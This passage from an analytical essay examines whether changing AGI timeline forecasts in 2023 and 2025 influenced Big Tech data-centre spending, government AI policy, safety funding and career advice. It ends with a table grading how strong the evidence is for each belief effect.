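The last test is an event study like the one on bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi chose model releases over earnings announcements partly because releases have less to do with financial results, which helps to separate beliefs from revenue. This choice does not separate beliefs from capability because, as they point out, investors learn from a release both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. The method also needs an outcome that is measured daily, such as a bond price, and nobody publishes a daily measure of how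 likely a parliament is to pass a law.

### 2023: shorter forecasts and flat spending

The Metaculus median for general AI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Chris_Leong's LessWrong post *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10* reported much of this shift in March 2023. The five companies therefore had most of 2023 to respond, but their capital expenditure fell from $155 billion in 2022 to $150 billion in 2023.

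The whole decline came from Amazon. In Wachter and Wachter's figures, its capex fell by $11 billion, while that of the other four companies rose from $91 billion to $97 billion. Amazon had doubled the size of its warehouse network in 18 months during the pandemic and spent less on warehouses and transport in 2023, so its lower capex is not evidence of what its managers thought of AI.

The companies' accounting years also hide some growth. Microsoft's figure for 2023 covers July 2022 to June 2023, so it includes several months before ChatGPT's release and only a few after GPT-4's. If Microsoft spread its spending evenly over each financial year, its capex rose from about $26 billion in calendar 2022 to $36 billion in calendar 2023. Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier and investor, so it had commercial reasons to spend as well as unusually good information about upcoming AI advances.

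Meta, by contrast, lowered its planned capex for 2023 in February of that year, from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion. Meta (2023) explained that it was moving to a cheaper data-centre design that could also run AI. It had cancelled several projects and written off $1.3 billion of data-centre assets. By its own count, Meta spent $28.1 billion that year, less than even the reduced plan.

A company that wants AI data centres has good reason to delay construction while it redesigns them. But Meta was not short of money. It had spent $27.9 billion buying back its own shares in 2022, and it authorised another $40 billion of buybacks when it lowered its capex plan. Its managers evidently did not think they needed every available dollar for a race to AGI. Meta announced the lower plan six weeks before GPT-4's release, so its managers may have changed their minds later in the year.

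If budgets and construction delay spending by about a year, the response to the forecasts of 2023 would appear in 2024, when the five companies' capex rose by 51 per cent. Such a delay is plausible, but it does not favour beliefs over the other explanations, because ChatGPT's customers and GPT-4's abilities were also apparent by early 2023, and a company responding only to these would have faced the same delay. The flat total in 2023 is therefore evidence against a large, immediate response to AGI forecasts, but not against a slower one.

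### 2025: longer forecasts and rising spending

Early in 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had persuaded many people that AGI was near. Over the rest of the year, expected timelines lengthened again. According to Wiblin, the Metaculus median for general AI moved from July 2031 to November 2033. (The dates given earlier, from slightly different times of year, imply a move of about three years.) The *AI 2027* forecasters also revised their forecasts, and the table shows their medians for when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

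| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | about 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers made the change look larger than it was. AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared 2027, the year it once considered most likely, with a different kind of estimate from its new model. The most likely year can come well before the median if a forecaster spreads the remaining probability over many later years. AI Futures Project also complained that the newspapers had presented forecasts based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's.

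Forecasters had technical reasons for the change. Training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, had not made models much better at messy tasks such as booking a flight. Wiblin also cited an estimate that more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from running them for longer on each question. Developers could not make a similar increase again without far more chips.

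For some months, many forecasts moved later even though AI progress had not slowed. The Epoch Capabilities Index began rising two to three times faster in September 2024 and kept up that pace in late 2025. Wiblin later withdrew part of the argument about thinking time, after a Redwood Research analysis found that AI systems still completed programming tasks for about 3 per cent of what a person would cost.

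The five companies' capex rose by 69 per cent in 2025. Part of this rise may come from orders that companies placed in the optimistic early months. But Microsoft also took on new commitments while forecasts were lengthening. According to figures Wachter and Wachter took from its filings, the value of its leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $155.1 billion in December. Leases leave that total when they start, so Microsoft must have signed at least $62 billion of new ones in six months. Some may have taken more than six months to negotiate.

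The companies' plans for 2026 are further evidence against delay. At the start of the year, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend a combined $640 billion or so, roughly 78 per cent more than in 2025. Their spending had risen by about 64 per cent in 2025. The Metaculus median was November 2033 in late January, so the companies were planning faster growth at about the time when forecast timelines were longest.

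Public AGI forecasts were therefore not the main influence on capex in this period. They may still have had some effect, which rapidly growing revenue could have outweighed. Executives may also have kept their own short timelines, although one senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that the disappointing results had lengthened their own timelines. And a median forecast of 2033 is still early enough to justify a great deal of building, particularly for a company that mostly cares about the chance of AGI in the next few years.

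Timelines then shortened again. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Companies raised their spending plans again that year, which is consistent with beliefs affecting investment. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue was growing at an annual rate of 700 per cent in the first half of 2026, so revenue, capability and beliefs were again changing together.

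### What everyone else did

| | 2023, as forecasts shortened | 2025, as many forecasts lengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies' capex | Fell by 3% | Rose by 69% |
| Governments | Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes; Biden issued his executive order | California and New York enacted laws on frontier AI; Washington tried to override state laws |
| Largest AI safety funder | Technical grants fell from $62 million to $43 million | AI safety funding rose from $168 million to $351 million |
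| Research and careers | OpenAI announced its four-year plan; MIRI turned to policy | 80,000 Hours focused on AGI and kept to that plan |

In 2023, governments responded within months, while the companies mostly did not. A government can set up a small testing body much faster than a company can build a data centre, so the difference does not show that ministers took the forecasts more seriously. Ministers had also just seen ChatGPT, and may have been responding to what it could do rather than to the forecasts.

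Longer forecasts cannot have started the campaign to override state AI laws, because it had begun by May 2025 and most of the lengthening came later. But they did give the campaign an argument, as Trump's advisers cited the disappointment over GPT-5 as proof that warnings of imminent AGI were wrong. Yet California's governor signed a law on frontier AI while forecasts were lengthening.

Both times, the largest safety funder's grants moved in the opposite direction from what would be expected if beliefs alone drove them. A staff shortage held grants back in 2023, and the funder expected to have much more money by 2025. Grants may also lag behind beliefs, because a funder has to hire people before it can spend more. The funder publishes annual totals, which cannot show whether its giving slowed in the second half of 2025.

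People already committed to short timelines hardly reacted when timelines lengthened. 80,000 Hours kept its strategy, and the *AI 2027* forecasters still thought that AGI might come soon and that people should prepare for it. The chance of early AGI may stay fairly high when a median moves from 2028 to 2030, so the weak reaction to this small change tells us little about whether a large change in forecasts mattered. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, and a move back to that date would surely have changed what he did.

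### Grading the belief effect

The grades in the table describe the quality of the evidence, not the size of the effect. A strong grade means that the change is hard to explain without altered expectations about future AI. A partial grade means that these expectations explain an identifiable part of the change, but capability, revenue or something else could explain the rest. An undetermined grade means that the tests cannot separate the causes.

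| Behaviour | Grade | Main reason | Data that could change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre spending | Partial | Companies built ahead of revenue, but longer AGI forecasts did not slow them | Approval dates for each project and the forecasts managers used |
| Investment in AI laboratories | Partial | Safe Superintelligence raised billions without a product, but other valuations grew with sales | Investors' own calculations, including the chance they gave AGI |
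| Bond yields | Undetermined | Yields moved around model releases, but several theories could explain why | Surveys of bond investors before and after a release |
| American race policy | Undetermined | Vance mentioned *AI 2027*, but chip controls came before it | Officials' estimates of how long a lead over China would matter |
| AI safety institutes | Partial | Britain planned tests for abilities that no model had, but ChatGPT probably set the timing | The advice ministers received in early 2023 |
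| Laws on advanced AI | Partial | Biden's threshold was above every existing model, but later laws also followed new evidence of danger | Legislators' private timelines, matched to their votes |
| Total AI safety funding | Undetermined | It moved against forecasts in both periods, and global health grants grew faster | The budget the funder would have set without new donors |
| Speed and choice of safety grants | Strong | The funder created a team for short timelines and cited them for its new methods | Whether its global health staff sped up in the same way |
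| Alignment research | Partial | MIRI and OpenAI cited deadlines, but better models also made experiments possible | Researchers' timelines when they started or dropped a project |
| Advice from 80,000 Hours | Strong | It had ranked AI first since 2016 and changed strategy when it thought AGI was closer | Internal records showing another reason, such as donors' wishes |
| Number of career changes | Undetermined | Nobody has counted people who moved because of a forecast | Applicants' timelines and their later jobs |

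The grade for data-centre spending depends on which expectations count. Amazon decided to build for generative AI before generative AI brought in much revenue, which is good evidence that expectations about future AI mattered. If only expectations of AGI counted, the grade would be undetermined. The companies' AI customers cite AGI dates, but there is no sign in the two periods that those dates changed the companies' own budgets. Investment models can't settle the question, because a boom that managers are certain will come next year justifies the same capital as one that has already arrived.

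Safety grants get a higher grade because more than one test suggests that beliefs about timelines affected them. Coefficient Giving's leaders named their shorter timelines as a reason, and the funder was paying to prevent dangers that had not yet arrived. The grade could still fall if its global health staff had also begun to approve grants after much shorter investigations, because the cause would then more probably be the pressure to give away a larger fortune.

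American policy on the AI race could have come from a belief in short timelines or from a wish for general industrial advantage. Officials who believed that AGI would arrive by 2028 should have cared most about China's access to chips over the next few years, while those who wanted an industrial advantage should have cared as much about 2035. Internal estimates of when a lead over China would matter could show which group wrote the rules, but governments rarely publish such estimates while a rival could still use them.

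Better measurements of belief would help in every row. Sources differ even on the most widely quoted forecast, the Metaculus median for AGI. Wachter and Wachter give it as about 2028 in March 2026, while Sarma and colleagues give about 2033 for early 2026. The 2028 date looks more like the site's median for weakly general AI. A study that used the wrong series could find that expected timelines had shortened when they had lengthened.

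The gap in evidence on the number of career changes may be the easiest to fill. The research fellowship MATS could ask every applicant for a probability that AGI will arrive within five years, before telling them whether they got in, and then record what they were doing two years later. If rejected applicants with short timelines kept trying to enter the field while equally qualified ones with long timelines went back to their old careers, the grade for career changes could rise to partial. That evidence alone could not raise it much further, because people who worry more about AI in general may both expect AGI sooner and try harder to enter the field.
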